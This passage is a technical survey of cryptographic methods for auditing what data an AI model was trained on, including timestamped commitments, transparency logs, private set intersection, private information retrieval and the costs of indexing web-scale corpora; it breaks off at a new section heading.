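In a messaging directory, each user's app can compare the directory's entry with the key on the user's own phone and raise an alarm if they differ. A training corpus lacks this safeguard because no outsider has a correct copy to compare with the commitment. A novelist can check that the developer's answer about a book matches the root, but does not know the right answer.

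### Fixing the date

The developer has to commit to the corpus before the auditor asks about specific data. The simplest evidence of this timing is a trusted timestamp. The developer sends the root to an independent service, which signs it together with the current time. The service learns nothing about the corpus, and an auditor can later check the signature.

A timestamp does not show that the developer committed to only one root. Before releasing a model, a developer could prepare one commitment that includes the virology protocol and another that omits it, get genuine timestamps for both, and later produce whichever suits the question. The auditor therefore also needs to know that the developer made no competing commitment for the same model.

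### Showing everyone the same root

A public append-only log can provide this assurance. Anyone can read such a log, and its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued security certificates for websites. Afterward, Certificate Transparency created public logs of certificates so that website owners could spot any issued without their permission. Sigstore keeps a similar log, called Rekor, for open-source software.

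To make an entry in Rekor, a developer proves its identity by logging in to an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that links a one-time signing key to that account. The developer signs the hash of its file and submits it. Rekor returns an inclusion proof for the new entry, and the developer can then throw the key away.

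Meiklejohn and colleagues use Rekor to sign finished models, so that users can tell whether they downloaded the same version as everyone else. They suggest publishing the corpus commitment alongside the model in a bill of materials, a standard list of a piece of software's components. Recording the commitment in Rekor as well would take little extra work. The entry should identify the model and contain the root, the VRF public key and the matching rule. An auditor could then search for other entries about the same model and ask the developer to explain any they find. The parties would have to agree in advance on which log and account to use, because otherwise the developer could put a second root somewhere that nobody looks.

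The log also makes it harder for a developer to show different roots to different auditors. If auditors accept roots directly from the developer, it could give a regulator one that omits the protocol and a publisher one that includes licensed books the model never trained on, and neither would notice. Auditors who take the root from the log all get the same one.

A dishonest log operator could still show two readers different versions of the log. Google's design for verifiable logs lets readers list all the entries and check that the log has only grown, but to detect such a split view they have to compare what they have seen. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) observed that most proposed transparency systems depend on users exchanging this information, and that the few protocols for doing so were not suited to near-term use. The difficulty is mainly the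 number of users. Millions of phone users cannot easily exchange this information, but a few regulators, evaluators and court experts could e-mail each other the log's 32-byte root.

*Parakeet* (2023), by Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, offers a more formal solution. It uses 3f + 1 independent witnesses, of which at most f may be dishonest or faulty, and a root is valid only if 2f + 1 of them sign it. With four witnesses, of which one may be dishonest, a root needs three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. Because an honest witness refuses to sign two conflicting roots, a developer can't get enough signatures for both.

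Melara and colleagues add a further deterrent for commitments that change over time. Each signed root includes the hash of the previous one, which links them into a chain. A developer that even once shows two auditors different roots must maintain both chains forever. If the auditors ever compare roots, the two signatures prove the deception.

### Data that arrives later

Meiklejohn and colleagues assume that the whole corpus exists when the developer commits to it. This assumption suits pre-training, but fine-tuning examples may arrive months later, conversations with users may accumulate after release, and reinforcement learning produces new text during training.

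The developer could make a separate dated commitment for each batch of new data. Proving that an item is present would then take an inclusion proof for only one batch, but proving that it is absent would take an exclusion proof for every batch. Chen and colleagues point out this problem for key directories that start a new database each time the key changes. With a new commitment every day for three years, proving absence would require over a thousand exclusion proofs. At about 1 kB each, they would total roughly a megabyte per query, which is inconvenient but feasible. The greater danger is that the auditor overlooks a batch, so the log has to show clearly how many batches there are.

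A better option is to keep one set that only grows. Micali and colleagues left efficient updates as an open question, and *Updatable Zero-Knowledge Sets* (2005) proposed that the owner publish a commitment to each update and a new commitment to the set. In *SEEMless* and its successors, the operator publishes a new root after each batch and proves that the new set contains the old one. A single exclusion proof against the latest root then shows that an item was absent from every version since the first commitment.

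Chen and colleagues also include in each answer the time when the developer added the item. An auditor could then tell whether the virology protocol came from the original web crawl or from a fine-tuning set added months later. This would matter when a developer has released several models trained on the same growing corpus, because an item added in June cannot have influenced a model finished in March. They also provide short extension proofs, which show that a later commitment includes an earlier one in its history. An auditor who saved the March root can use one to confirm that the June root continues the same chain.

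Someone still has to check each update, and the work grows with the number of items added. The check reveals how many items are new. It can also reveal that a particular item was added, if an auditor asked about it earlier and was told it was absent. That leak could be useful to a publisher watching for its own books.

The dates should also be public. A draft internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) describes a suitable way to do this. Whenever the prefix tree changes, the operator adds its new root and the current time to a second, append-only tree. People can then easily look up an item in the prefix tree and use the second tree to check that nobody has rewritten the history.

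For reinforcement learning, the developer could commit to the tasks before training starts, but it would have to commit to the model's own attempts during training, as the model produces them. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that adds a hash of the data in each training step to a signed, append-only chain. Outsiders can then query whether a given item was in the recorded data. Liu and Sharma tested the software on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Committing at every step leaves a developer little time to remove an awkward item from the records, whereas a developer that commits once a month can rewrite up to a month of them.

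If a user exercises the right to have personal data deleted, the developer can delete the text and the random string but keep the leaf, so the set still only grows. The leaf is a hash that reveals nothing about the text. If the user later supplies a copy of the conversation and asks whether it was in the corpus, the developer can recompute its position and show that that position is occupied. Removing the leaf would be worse for an audit, because the model may already have learned from the conversation.

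### What the proofs leave open

Everything so far concerns the commitment. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not show that the commitment accurately represents the training data, and that the proofs are meaningful only with some other assurance that it does.

They suggest three ways to close the gap but leave all of them to future work. A trusted party such as a regulator could examine the data and the training record, the developer could publish a zero-knowledge proof of the training itself, or secure hardware could form the commitment while the model trains. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, reviewed the tools for each stage from raw data to a model's answers and found that nobody had yet connected them into one verifiable chain.

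## Asking without revealing the item: private set intersection

With a zero-knowledge set, the developer has to see an item before it can prove whether the item is in the corpus. Private set intersection (PSI) is a protocol that removes this requirement. It lets two parties, each with a private list, learn only which items they share. The auditor's list would be the 500 benchmark questions or a set of hazardous documents, and the developer's would be the corpus. Both sides would use the same matching rule.

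### Why the question needs protecting

A private benchmark question is at risk as soon as the developer has a copy, even if nobody plans to train on it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of evaluation papers which found that 42 percent of the papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers tested the models through services that did not promise to keep conversations out of training. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked test samples from 263 benchmarks.

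A list of hazardous documents is itself hazardous, because it saves readers the work of finding out which ones matter. Sending hashes instead does not help much, because the developer could hash the pages in a web crawl and look for matches.

*Scaling Mobile Private Contact Discovery to Billions of Users* (Hetz, Schneider and Weinert, 2023) studies how a messaging app can find out which of a phone's contacts are registered users without uploading the address book. An audit of training data also compares a short private list with billions of entries.

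Hiding the questions during this check does little to keep them secret if the evaluator then sends them to the model through the developer's ordinary interface. *TRUCE* also supports private benchmarking, which means testing a model without showing its developer the questions. One option is to run the model and the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a chip that can sign a statement of which code it ran. For Llama 2 7B, this added about 1 percent to the time per question.

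Another option is secure multi-party computation, in which the evaluator's and developer's machines exchange encrypted data to compute the result together. This doesn't require trusting the hardware, but each question took 12.3 seconds instead of 0.05, and 5,153 questions generated about 199,000 GB of traffic. At that rate, the 500-question benchmark would take under two hours and generate about 19,000 GB. The version Rajore and colleagues tested also assumes that both sides follow the protocol.

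Public tests need less protection. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) proposes that the developer and an outside party jointly publish overlap statistics, while the developer still controls access to the training data. The proposal does not use cryptography, so someone has to compare the test questions with the training data in readable form.

### The Diffie–Hellman protocol

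The oldest way to do PSI uses the arithmetic of Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Suppose the auditor holds items a and b, and the developer holds b and c. A public hash function turns a, b and c into 2, 3 and 4. The auditor picks the secret key 5 and the developer picks 3. They both work modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The auditor raises its hashes to the power 5. Since 2⁵ = 32 leaves 9 and 3⁵ = 243 leaves 13, it sends 9 and 13.
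2. The developer raises these to the power 3 and returns the results, 16 and 12, in the same order.
3. The developer raises its own hashes to the power 3. Since 3³ = 27 leaves 4 and 4³ = 64 leaves 18, it sends 4 and 18.
4. The auditor raises these to the power 5 and gets 12 and 3.

The auditor now has {16, 12} for its own items and {12, 3} for the developer's. Only 12 appears in both, and it came from the auditor's second item, so b is in the corpus and a is not. The values for b agree because both sides end up with 3¹⁵, regardless of the order in which the powers are applied.

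The developer learns that the auditor asked about two items, but not which items or whether any matched. An auditor can also hide the exact number by adding random dummy items. In *PIR-PSI* (Demmler, Rindal and colleagues, 2018), a protocol for finding contacts, the server learns only the approximate size of the user's list.

The protocol gives no protection modulo 23, because the three hashes belong to a group of only 11 numbers, which leaves 10 useful keys. A developer that suspects the auditor holds item *a* can compute 2¹, 2², 2³, … until it reaches 9 at the fifth step. It then knows that the key is 5 and can test any other item. Sharma (2026) uses a group with about 2²⁵⁵ elements in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*. The best known general methods for recovering a key in a group of that size take roughly 2¹²⁷ steps, far more than any computer can perform.

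### Oblivious pseudorandom functions

An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) lets the developer encrypt the corpus once instead of processing billions of items again for every auditor. The developer holds a key, and the auditor supplies an item and gets its keyed value without revealing the item to the developer or learning the key.

In the example, the auditor has 16 for item a after step 2. It can remove its own key, 5, by raising 16 to the power 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, the size of the group. The result is 8, or 2³, which is the value the developer's key alone would give. The same step turns 12, the number for item b, into 4. The auditor can then compare 8 and 4 with the developer's list of 4 and 18, and again finds b.

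The developer can therefore apply its key to the whole corpus once and give every auditor the same list. The entries look random, and an auditor can test an item against them only through the blinded exchange with the developer. The exchange involves only the auditor's items, so the work it requires does not grow with the corpus.

### Searching a very large list

The encrypted list is still large, so Hetz and colleagues compress it with a Cuckoo filter, a table that stores a 32-bit tag for each entry. Two different entries occasionally have the same tag in the same place, which can cause a false match, but the chance is only about 1 in 500 million per item, or about one in a million for all 500 questions. For 2³¹ entries (roughly 2.1 billion), the filter takes up 9 GB, which is too much for a phone, so the phone fetches only the parts it needs.

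They do this without revealing which parts by using private information retrieval (PIR), a protocol for reading one record from a database without showing the database's owner which record it was. Their version needs two servers. Suppose the auditor wants record 5. The first server has already given it several random sets of records, each combined into one value with XOR, which cancels anything applied twice. One of these sets contains records 2, 5 and 7. The auditor asks the second server for the XOR of records 2 and 7, and combining this with the first server's value leaves record 5. Using the same set again would leak information, so the auditor replaces it with a new random set that also contains record 5. It asks the first server for the XOR of the new set without record 5, then combines the result with the record 5 it already has. Neither server receives a request that includes record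 5.

The two operators must not share what they see. In an audit, the developer could run the first server and an independent body could run the second, which would hold only encrypted entries. Hetz and colleagues note that the Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, already runs independent servers of this kind for private statistics.

The table gives the published figures for 1,024 queries and an extrapolation to 500 queries against 10 billion items, a list about 4.7 times as long as the one used for the published figures. Nobody has run the larger case. The extrapolation assumes that resource use grows in proportion to the length of the list.

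| | Whole filter, 2.1 billion (published) | Whole filter, 10 billion (extrapolated) | Two-server PIR, 2.1 billion (published) | Two-server PIR, 10 billion (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the list, once | 4.5 hours | 21 hours | 4.5 hours | 21 hours |
| Server preparation per auditor | none | none | 9 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Download before the first query | 9 GB | 42 GB | 0.28 GB | 1.3 GB |
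| Answering all queries over Wi-Fi | 0.6 seconds | under 1 second | 1.4 seconds | a few seconds |

A 42 GB download is too slow for a phone user, but an auditor with an office connection could finish it in about ten minutes. For a handful of auditors, sending the whole filter is probably better, since it needs no second server. These figures assume one entry per document. If the parties instead match 13-word runs and the corpus contains 10 trillion of them, the filter grows to about 42 TB.

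Single-server PIR also avoids the second operator but needs more computation. The server has to process every record for each query, because skipping one would reveal that the auditor did not want it. *One Server for the Price of Two* describes DoublePIR, a scheme that scans 7.4 GB per second on one processor core. For a 1 GB database, the client first downloads 16 MB and then exchanges 345 KB per query. As a rough extrapolation, one core would need about 6 seconds to scan the 42 GB filter, so 500 questions with two lookups each would take about an hour and a half.

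Web browsers already search lists of this size when they check whether a password has leaked. Hetz and colleagues put the number of leaked credentials at about 12.5 billion. To keep the download small, the browser reveals the first few bits of the password's hash and fetches only the matching part of the encrypted list. With a 20-bit prefix and a corpus of 10 billion documents, each part would hold about 9,500 entries. Revealing the prefix seems to give away too much for a private benchmark, because if the question were in the corpus, the developer could look through those entries' documents for anything that resembles a test question.

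PSI between two large lists is also practical. Sharma's review of the field reports that current protocols can compare two lists of a million items in under six seconds over a 100 Mbit/s connection, and that an older design handles a billion items using an outside server.

### Revealing only the number of matches

An evaluator may need to know only how many of the 500 questions are in the corpus. The Diffie–Hellman protocol can be limited to this count by having the developer shuffle the values in step 2 before returning them. The auditor still sees that one of its two items matches, but can no longer tell whether it was a or b. Researchers have worked on count-only PSI since at least 2012, the date of a protocol cited in *PrivacyGo* (2025), a paper on measuring advertising. Related threshold protocols reveal the shared items only if there are enough of them.

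A count of matches reveals less about the developer's sources to its rivals, but is also less useful to the evaluator. If 100 questions match, the evaluator knows that the score is unreliable but cannot drop those 100 and score the model on the rest. The developer must also require a minimum number of genuine items, because the count for a list of one real question and 499 random strings would reveal whether that question matched.

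### A developer can enter a false list

Ordinary PSI does not check that the parties enter their real lists. In the example, a developer that wants to hide b sends only 18 in step 3. The auditor turns it into 3, finds no match with 16 or 12, and concludes that neither of its items is in the corpus. The developer could also use one key for its own list and another for the auditor's values, so that hardly anything would match.

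Hetz and colleagues recognise that a dishonest server could enter a different list. They consider it reasonable to assume that messaging companies will not do this, because the companies are bound by law and would risk money and reputation if caught. A developer that has trained on forbidden data has a stronger motive to cheat, and the purpose of an audit is to get a correct answer. Bluemke and colleagues call the missing safeguard "input verification", meaning evidence that the information entering a computation comes from a trusted source or has a stated property. They observe that keeping inputs private can conflict with checking them.

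An auditor can use decoys to catch crude cheating. It mixes its real queries with pages that the corpus almost certainly contains, such as popular encyclopedia articles, and the developer cannot tell which are which. If the decoys don't match, the developer has used a wrong key or an empty list. But decoys do not help against a developer that enters its whole corpus except for the virology papers.

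Authorised PSI adds a trusted judge. In the version by Falzon and colleagues that Sharma reviews, the judge inspects and signs the client's list, and the protocol accepts only signed items. In an audit, the client is the auditor, so this stops the auditor from checking unapproved items but doesn't stop the developer from submitting a false corpus. The judge could in principle also certify the developer's list, but would have to inspect the corpus and know it was complete.

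### Joining a private question to the committed tree

A better remedy is to make the developer use the list it has already committed to. The verifiable random function (VRF) behind the committed tree makes this possible because it uses the same arithmetic as the blinded exchange. An item x has the value y = H1(x)^sk, which determines its position in the tree. The auditor can obtain y without showing x:

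1. The auditor picks a random number r and sends B = H1(x)^r.
2. The developer returns C = B^sk, with a proof that C and the published key pk = g^sk have the same exponent.
3. The auditor checks the proof and removes r by computing C^(1/r), which equals y.

Here 1/r is the number that cancels r, as 9 cancelled 5 in the example. The proof is a pair of numbers computed as for an ordinary VRF value, but with B in place of H1(x) and C in place of y. With this proof, the developer can no longer switch keys unnoticed. Cryptographers call this construction a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function.

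The auditor still has to find out whether the position is occupied, but asking openly would undo the secrecy. If the item is present, the developer can look up what it stored there. If it is absent, the developer can record the position, check every page it later collects against that position, and recognise the benchmark question once it appears online.

The simplest solution is to give the auditor all the positions and leaf hashes. For 10 billion items at 64 bytes each, that is 640 GB. The auditor rebuilds the tree, confirms that its root matches the published one, and looks up any position on its own machine. If the developer left an item out, the roots would not match. The auditor learns the exact number of items, but the positions and hashes reveal nothing about the items' contents.

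PIR could shrink the download by fetching only the path to one position, which the auditor would check against the root. This needs care, because a dishonest developer could corrupt one branch, and a complaint from the auditor would then reveal that the auditor had looked there.

Nobody appears to have built this combination for training data, though several projects contain parts of it. *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) lets rights holders ask a developer for proofs that their data was or was not in the training set. Sun and Zhang tested the proofs on 50,000 small images from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset. With SHA-256, checking 1,000 absent images took 53 milliseconds and checking 1,000 present ones took 17 seconds. They describe the protocol as private between all parties, but their short paper includes no step that blinds the question. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing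 Federated Learning of Language Models* (2024) uses private matching to remove duplicate training text held by different parties that train a model together.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes another approach that might help with reworded items. Each party commits to its list, and a language model compares the lists by meaning inside an attested environment, which proves what code it is running. Without extra defences, the model revealed private items, and under adversarial questioning Ministral-8B had a leakage score of 1.00, the maximum. The researchers added two defences and conclude that these prevent leakage. With both in place, the three models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 out of 1 on F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed and false matches. These scores are too low to rely on the system when it reports no match.

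### The Delft protocol

Sharma's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology combines private matching with proof of training, though only for very small models. It considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. The bank cannot simply hand the records to an auditor, because that might breach European data protection law again. Sharma rejects ordinary PSI because both parties must be online at the same time and the protocol leaves no evidence that a court could check months later.

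The protocol has three parties: the bank, the company that trains the model, and the auditor.

1. Before training, the bank commits to its records with the zero-knowledge set of Micali and colleagues and publishes the root.
2. The company, also before training, publishes a commitment to each row of its training data, which is one customer, and to each column, such as the credit limit.
3. After training, the company uses the column commitments to prove that it calculated each training step correctly.
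4. The bank takes each row commitment and proves whether that row is in its own set.
5. The auditor checks all the proofs and gets a list of the rows that came from the bank, without seeing any customer's data.

Sharma used records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, with 23 features each. In the matching test, the bank and the company each held 4,096 records, and between 5 and 100 percent of the company's records came from the bank. The auditor identified every shared record and flagged no others. Sharma did not try to forge any proofs, so the test shows only that the protocol works when everyone is honest. A proof for one record is about 20 KB, and the thesis gives several figures for the time needed to check a proof of presence, from 3.7 to 7.9 milliseconds.

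The published timings for the training proofs cover at most 256 records. At that size, with all 23 features, the company took about 3 seconds per training step, the auditor took about half a second to check it, and the proof was 80 KB. Sharma estimates that the full 30,000 records would take about 6 minutes per step, or 10 hours for 100 steps. The models are linear and logistic regressions, which have one weight per feature, while a language model has billions.

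The protocol would be hard to apply to a web corpus because the auditor has to check a proof for every row the developer trained on, even if the data owner is worried about only a few items. By extrapolation from Sharma's figures, 10 billion documents would require 200 TB of proofs. Checking them at 4.5 milliseconds each would take about 17 months on a single processor core.

The row commitments are also guessable. They contain no random string, because the bank and the company must get the same value for the same record. Sharma acknowledges the risk for data with few possible values, and it would also apply to public web pages. The matching is exact, so a company could avoid detection by changing one digit in each stolen record.

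The gap Sharma considers most urgent is that nothing links the row commitments to the column commitments. A dishonest company could publish row commitments to clean data and column commitments to the stolen records, train on the stolen records and pass both checks.

### Auditors who ask too much

PSI makes it harder for the developer to stop an auditor from mapping its sources, because the developer cannot read the queries and so cannot spot a suspicious pattern in them. Messaging apps have already had this problem. *All the Numbers are US*, a study of WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram by Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, found that an attacker with very few resources could still crawl the apps' user databases on a large scale by submitting possible phone numbers. Hetz and colleagues recommend limiting the number of queries for this reason.

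A developer can limit the number of questions because every new item requires a calculation with the developer's secret key, even if the auditor has downloaded the whole encrypted list. But 500 questions are enough to test one page from each of 500 websites. If the rule is based on 13-word runs, the limit has to be much higher. The duck question contains 40 runs, so 500 questions of that length need 20,000 lookups, which a dishonest auditor could use to test 20,000 websites.

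Authorised PSI fits this problem well because a regulator could approve the auditor's list before the developer answers. The developer would then know that the list contained benchmark questions and not a survey of its sources. Sharma describes a partial version in which the approver sees only a sample of the list, which would limit exposure of hazardous documents. Auditors who share their results could still combine their allowances, so the developer and the regulator would need to set one limit across all auditors.

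A tight limit on lookups also hinders honest auditors. An evaluator who wants to catch translated copies has to look up each question in several languages, and using five languages would raise the number of lookups from 20,000 to about 100,000.

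## What committing to and searching a web-scale corpus costs

Committing to whole documents is cheap, even for a corpus of trillions of tokens. Most of the expense comes from matching short passages inside documents and storing the data for years.

### How large current corpora are

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion for an Nvidia model. Llama 3, from 2024, used 15.6 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 but has disclosed no total for the newer Qwen3.8, according to Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*

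The estimates below are for 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the Llama 3 corpus. Estimates for a corpus like DeepSeek's would be a little more than twice as large. With the Qwen3.8 tokenizer, Zhang and colleagues measured 4.43 bytes per token for English web pages, 4.37 for Chinese ones and 3.47 for code. At about 4 bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens come to about 60 TB of text.

### Hashing the text and building the tree

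Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 1 TB file in 800 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processor cores. At that rate, 60 TB would take about 13 hours, but this estimate is based on one large file, and billions of small documents would add some overhead. The disk was the main bottleneck, so a developer could save time by hashing each document as it writes the corpus to disk.

If the average document has 1,500 tokens, the corpus contains 10 billion documents. At the same team's rate of 100 million entries in 96 seconds, building the tree would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. The team could produce or check one proof in tens of microseconds, and this should stay fast because a tree 100 times as large is only about seven levels deeper.

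The tree estimate is uncertain, partly because Meiklejohn and colleagues do not say whether the 96 seconds include computing the VRF, the keyed function that gives each item its secret position. Their rate is about 1 microsecond per entry, while Hetz and colleagues needed about 7.5 microseconds per entry for a similar calculation in their contact-discovery tests. If the 96 seconds exclude the VRF, computing it at the slower rate would add about 21 hours for 10 billion documents.

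Memory is the other constraint, and the tests stopped at 100 million entries because a larger tree did not fit. The positions and leaf hashes of 10 billion documents take up 640 GB, which many machines would have to keep on disk. Since the VRF scatters items at random, inserting them one by one could require a separate disk read for each. A developer could avoid this by sorting all the positions and then building the tree in one pass. Meiklejohn and colleagues think disk storage would probably allow tens of billions of entries, but they have not tried it.

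### Why short passages cost so much more

To match a question in the middle of a long page, the developer can commit to fixed-length windows of text, one starting at each token. This increases the number of entries in the corpus from 10 billion to 15 trillion.

At the same rate, building this tree would take one machine 167 days, and the VRF could add another 3.6 years. The leaf hashes alone would take up 480 TB, eight times as much as the text, and the positions would take up another 480 TB.

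More machines would shorten the wait without reducing the total work. The prefix tree is easy to divide among 256 machines, each building the branch for positions that begin with a different 8 bits. That would cut the 167 days to about 16 hours.

Dropping repeated windows would save very little. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) found that only about 1.6 percent of the 50-character strings in a large part of the Pile, an open corpus, occurred more than once in that part.

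### Committing to fewer windows

The developer can keep only a fraction of the windows, as long as the auditor can work out which ones. In one method, the developer keeps the window with the smallest hash from every group of 40 consecutive windows. These groups overlap and often pick the same window, so the developer keeps 2 out of every 41 windows on average.

If a page contains an exact copy of the duck question, the question's 40 runs of 13 words form one of the page's groups. The auditor can therefore apply the rule to the question alone and get a run that the developer must also have kept. Keeping only the selected runs reduces the 15 trillion entries to about 730 billion. However, changing one word in the selected run can hide the copy, and a developer that knows the rule can work out which word to change.

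Content-defined chunking divides text into pieces at points that depend on the words. For example, a program could hash the last few words at each position and start a new piece whenever the hash ends in six zero bits, which happens about once every 64 positions. If someone adds a sentence to a page, only the pieces near it change. With pieces of fixed length, every later piece would shift and get a different hash.

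Splitting the corpus into pieces of 64 tokens would give about 230 billion entries. That length suits the virology protocol, which probably contains several complete pieces, but the duck question might not contain even one.

### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that records which items are in a set without storing the items. To add an item, a program uses several hash functions to choose positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To look up an item, it checks the same positions. If any bit is still 0, the item is absent. If all are 1, the item is probably present, but other items may have set those bits.

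For n items, m bits and k hash functions, the chance of a false match is approximately

p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With 14 bits per item and 10 hash functions, p is about 0.12 percent. A filter for all 15 trillion windows at that rate would take up about 26 TB, compared with 480 TB for the leaf hashes.

Marone and Van Durme save more space by storing only non-overlapping strings of 50 characters. The auditor looks up every 50-character string in the item, including overlapping ones. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters contains one complete stored string, so the search will always find it. Their filter for the Pile took about 12 hours to build on 40 processor cores and occupies 27 GB, about 3 percent of the original data. They set a target false-match rate of 0.1 percent and measured 0.07 percent. Lowering the target to 0.01 percent would increase the size to about 36 GB.

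Even a false-match rate of 0.1 percent causes problems when checking a whole benchmark. The duck question has 280 characters and therefore 231 strings to look up, so it has a 21 percent chance of at least one false match. In a benchmark of 500 such questions, about 100 would match by accident. The remedy is to look for chains of matches exactly 50 characters apart. An exact copy of the duck question would produce a chain of at least four, while Marone and Van Durme found no chains in newspaper articles written after the Pile was assembled.

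Very short items are still hard to find. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), which uses this kind of filter to look for small pieces of code, notes that this method undercounts duplicates. Adding the surrounding code makes a snippet long enough to search for, but a match may then cover only the added code.

*StarCoder* (2023) released a 26 GB filter of its code model's training data, so this approach is already practical for a developer willing to share one. But an ordinary filter lets anyone test whether a public web page is in the corpus. A developer who wants to prevent this could add VRF values instead of plain hashes, but for 60 TB of text this would take about 1.2 trillion VRF calculations, or roughly 105 days on one machine at the rate Hetz and colleagues report.

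A developer could also commit to the filter with a Merkle tree and prove that an item is absent by revealing a zero bit at one of the positions the item hashes to. Someone would still have to rebuild the filter from the committed text to check that the developer had not left anything out.

### Full-text indexes

A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a computer can find them without reading the whole text. The search engine infini-gram uses this method, but its index is about six times as large as the text, or 360 TB for the 60 TB corpus.

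*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44 percent of the text's size with an FM-index, a compressed structure that stores only some of the positions and recalculates the rest when needed. The researchers indexed 46 TB in 50 days on one 128-core machine and estimate that 75 machines could have done it in 19 hours. Counting the copies of a very short phrase took at most 0.4 seconds, and counting those of a 1,000-character phrase took up to 25 seconds.

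The parties can search such an index for passages of any length, so they do not have to choose a window length before building it. But the index cannot prove that a passage is absent, and a dishonest developer could falsely report that a search found nothing. The developer also cannot safely give the index to an auditor, because anyone who has it can reconstruct the text. The index is most useful for finding an item that the developer then proves is in the committed tree, or for an inspector who has permission to see the corpus.

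### Indexing the auditor's questions instead

To compare benchmark problems with research papers, Li and colleagues indexed the 13-word runs in their 4,027 problems instead of those in the papers, then scanned the papers and counted matches. One workstation compared 12.9 billion runs from the papers with the problems, using about 6 GB of memory.

The memory required depends on the size of the benchmark, so a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need no more memory than a smaller one. The program would have to read the entire corpus for each new batch of questions, which would take at least 13 hours at the disk speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured. Several auditors could share one pass through the corpus.

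Li and colleagues point out that a company can run their code on a private corpus without disclosing it. But the company would need the benchmark questions, or at least their hashes, and the auditor would have to trust the reported result. A private benchmark would therefore need a neutral party to run the search.

The table compares these methods for the 60 TB corpus. All the figures are extrapolations. The tree times exclude any extra time for the VRF, and tree storage counts 64 bytes per entry for its position and leaf hash.

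| Method | Entries | Storage | Time on one machine | Can prove absence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of whole documents | 10 billion | 0.64 TB | 3 hours | yes |
| Tree of every window | 15 trillion | 960 TB | 167 days | yes |
| Tree of 2 in 41 windows | 730 billion | 47 TB | 8 days | only for the selected windows |
| Tree of 64-token pieces | 230 billion | 15 TB | 3 days | only for complete pieces |
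| Bloom filter, 50-character strings | 1.2 trillion | 2 TB | 3 weeks | yes, if the filter is complete |
| FM-index | n/a | 26 TB | 9 weeks | no |
| Index of the auditor's questions | n/a | a few GB of memory | at least 13 hours per batch | no |

### Public lookup tools

Anyone can already search open corpora without asking a developer. Xu and colleagues run a public search page covering 45.6 TB of text, including the Pile and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. They used its index to check 24 benchmarks and found overlap for up to 40 percent of the entries in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

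*Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models*, a directory from the non-profit research institute Ai2, lists two tools that let people look for their own work and opt out. HaveIBeenTrained covers the image collection LAION, and AmIInTheStack covers The Stack, a large collection of open-source code.

These tools do not show what a company with a closed corpus used. A page in Common Crawl may have failed the company's filters, and the company may have bought the same text elsewhere. Searching several open corpora can also be less thorough than it seems, because their contents can overlap. Li and colleagues found that the research papers in two other datasets, Dolma and ProofPile-2, were copies of the RedPajama collection they had already checked.

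### Keeping the data and deleting it

A dispute about training data may begin years after a model's release. To answer questions about whole documents, the developer needs only the tree, the secret key and the random strings, which together take about 1 TB. But it needs the original text to answer questions under a new matching rule, let an inspector look at the corpus or replay part of the training. It cannot rely on crawling the web again because pages change and disappear.

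Storing 60 TB costs about $14,000 a year, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month. An auditor who wants to check how the developer filtered its data would also need the unfiltered crawl. Xu and colleagues put all of Common Crawl at about 1,000 TB, which would cost $240,000 a year at the same price.

People may also ask the developer to delete their data, an option Ai2 considers essential. The developer can keep a deleted document's leaf in the tree, but it can't exactly replay the training steps that used the document without its text. If a run has a million steps of 15 million tokens each, deleting 10,000 random documents could affect almost 1 percent of the steps.

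Search structures make deletion harder. Clearing a document's bits in a Bloom filter could cause a false "no" for another document that shares them. An FM-index contains the text, so the developer has to rebuild the affected part. Xu and colleagues divided their corpora into parts of up to 700 GB, and each took 12 to 19 hours to index, so it would make sense to process deletion requests in batches.

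An independent body could hold the key to an encrypted archive of deleted documents, so that the developer could no longer read them but a court could. Whether this would count as deletion depends on the law that applies.

### Images and video

Image and video datasets take up far more space than text datasets but contain fewer items. A billion images of 200 kB each would total 200 TB. At the rates above, hashing them would take about 44 hours and building the tree would take 16 minutes. A million hours of video at 1 GB per hour would take more than nine days to hash.

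Defining a match is harder. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash. Developers can use perceptual fingerprints, which stay similar when images look similar, but a hash tree cannot test fingerprints for similarity, just as it cannot for reworded text.

### Recording what training actually used

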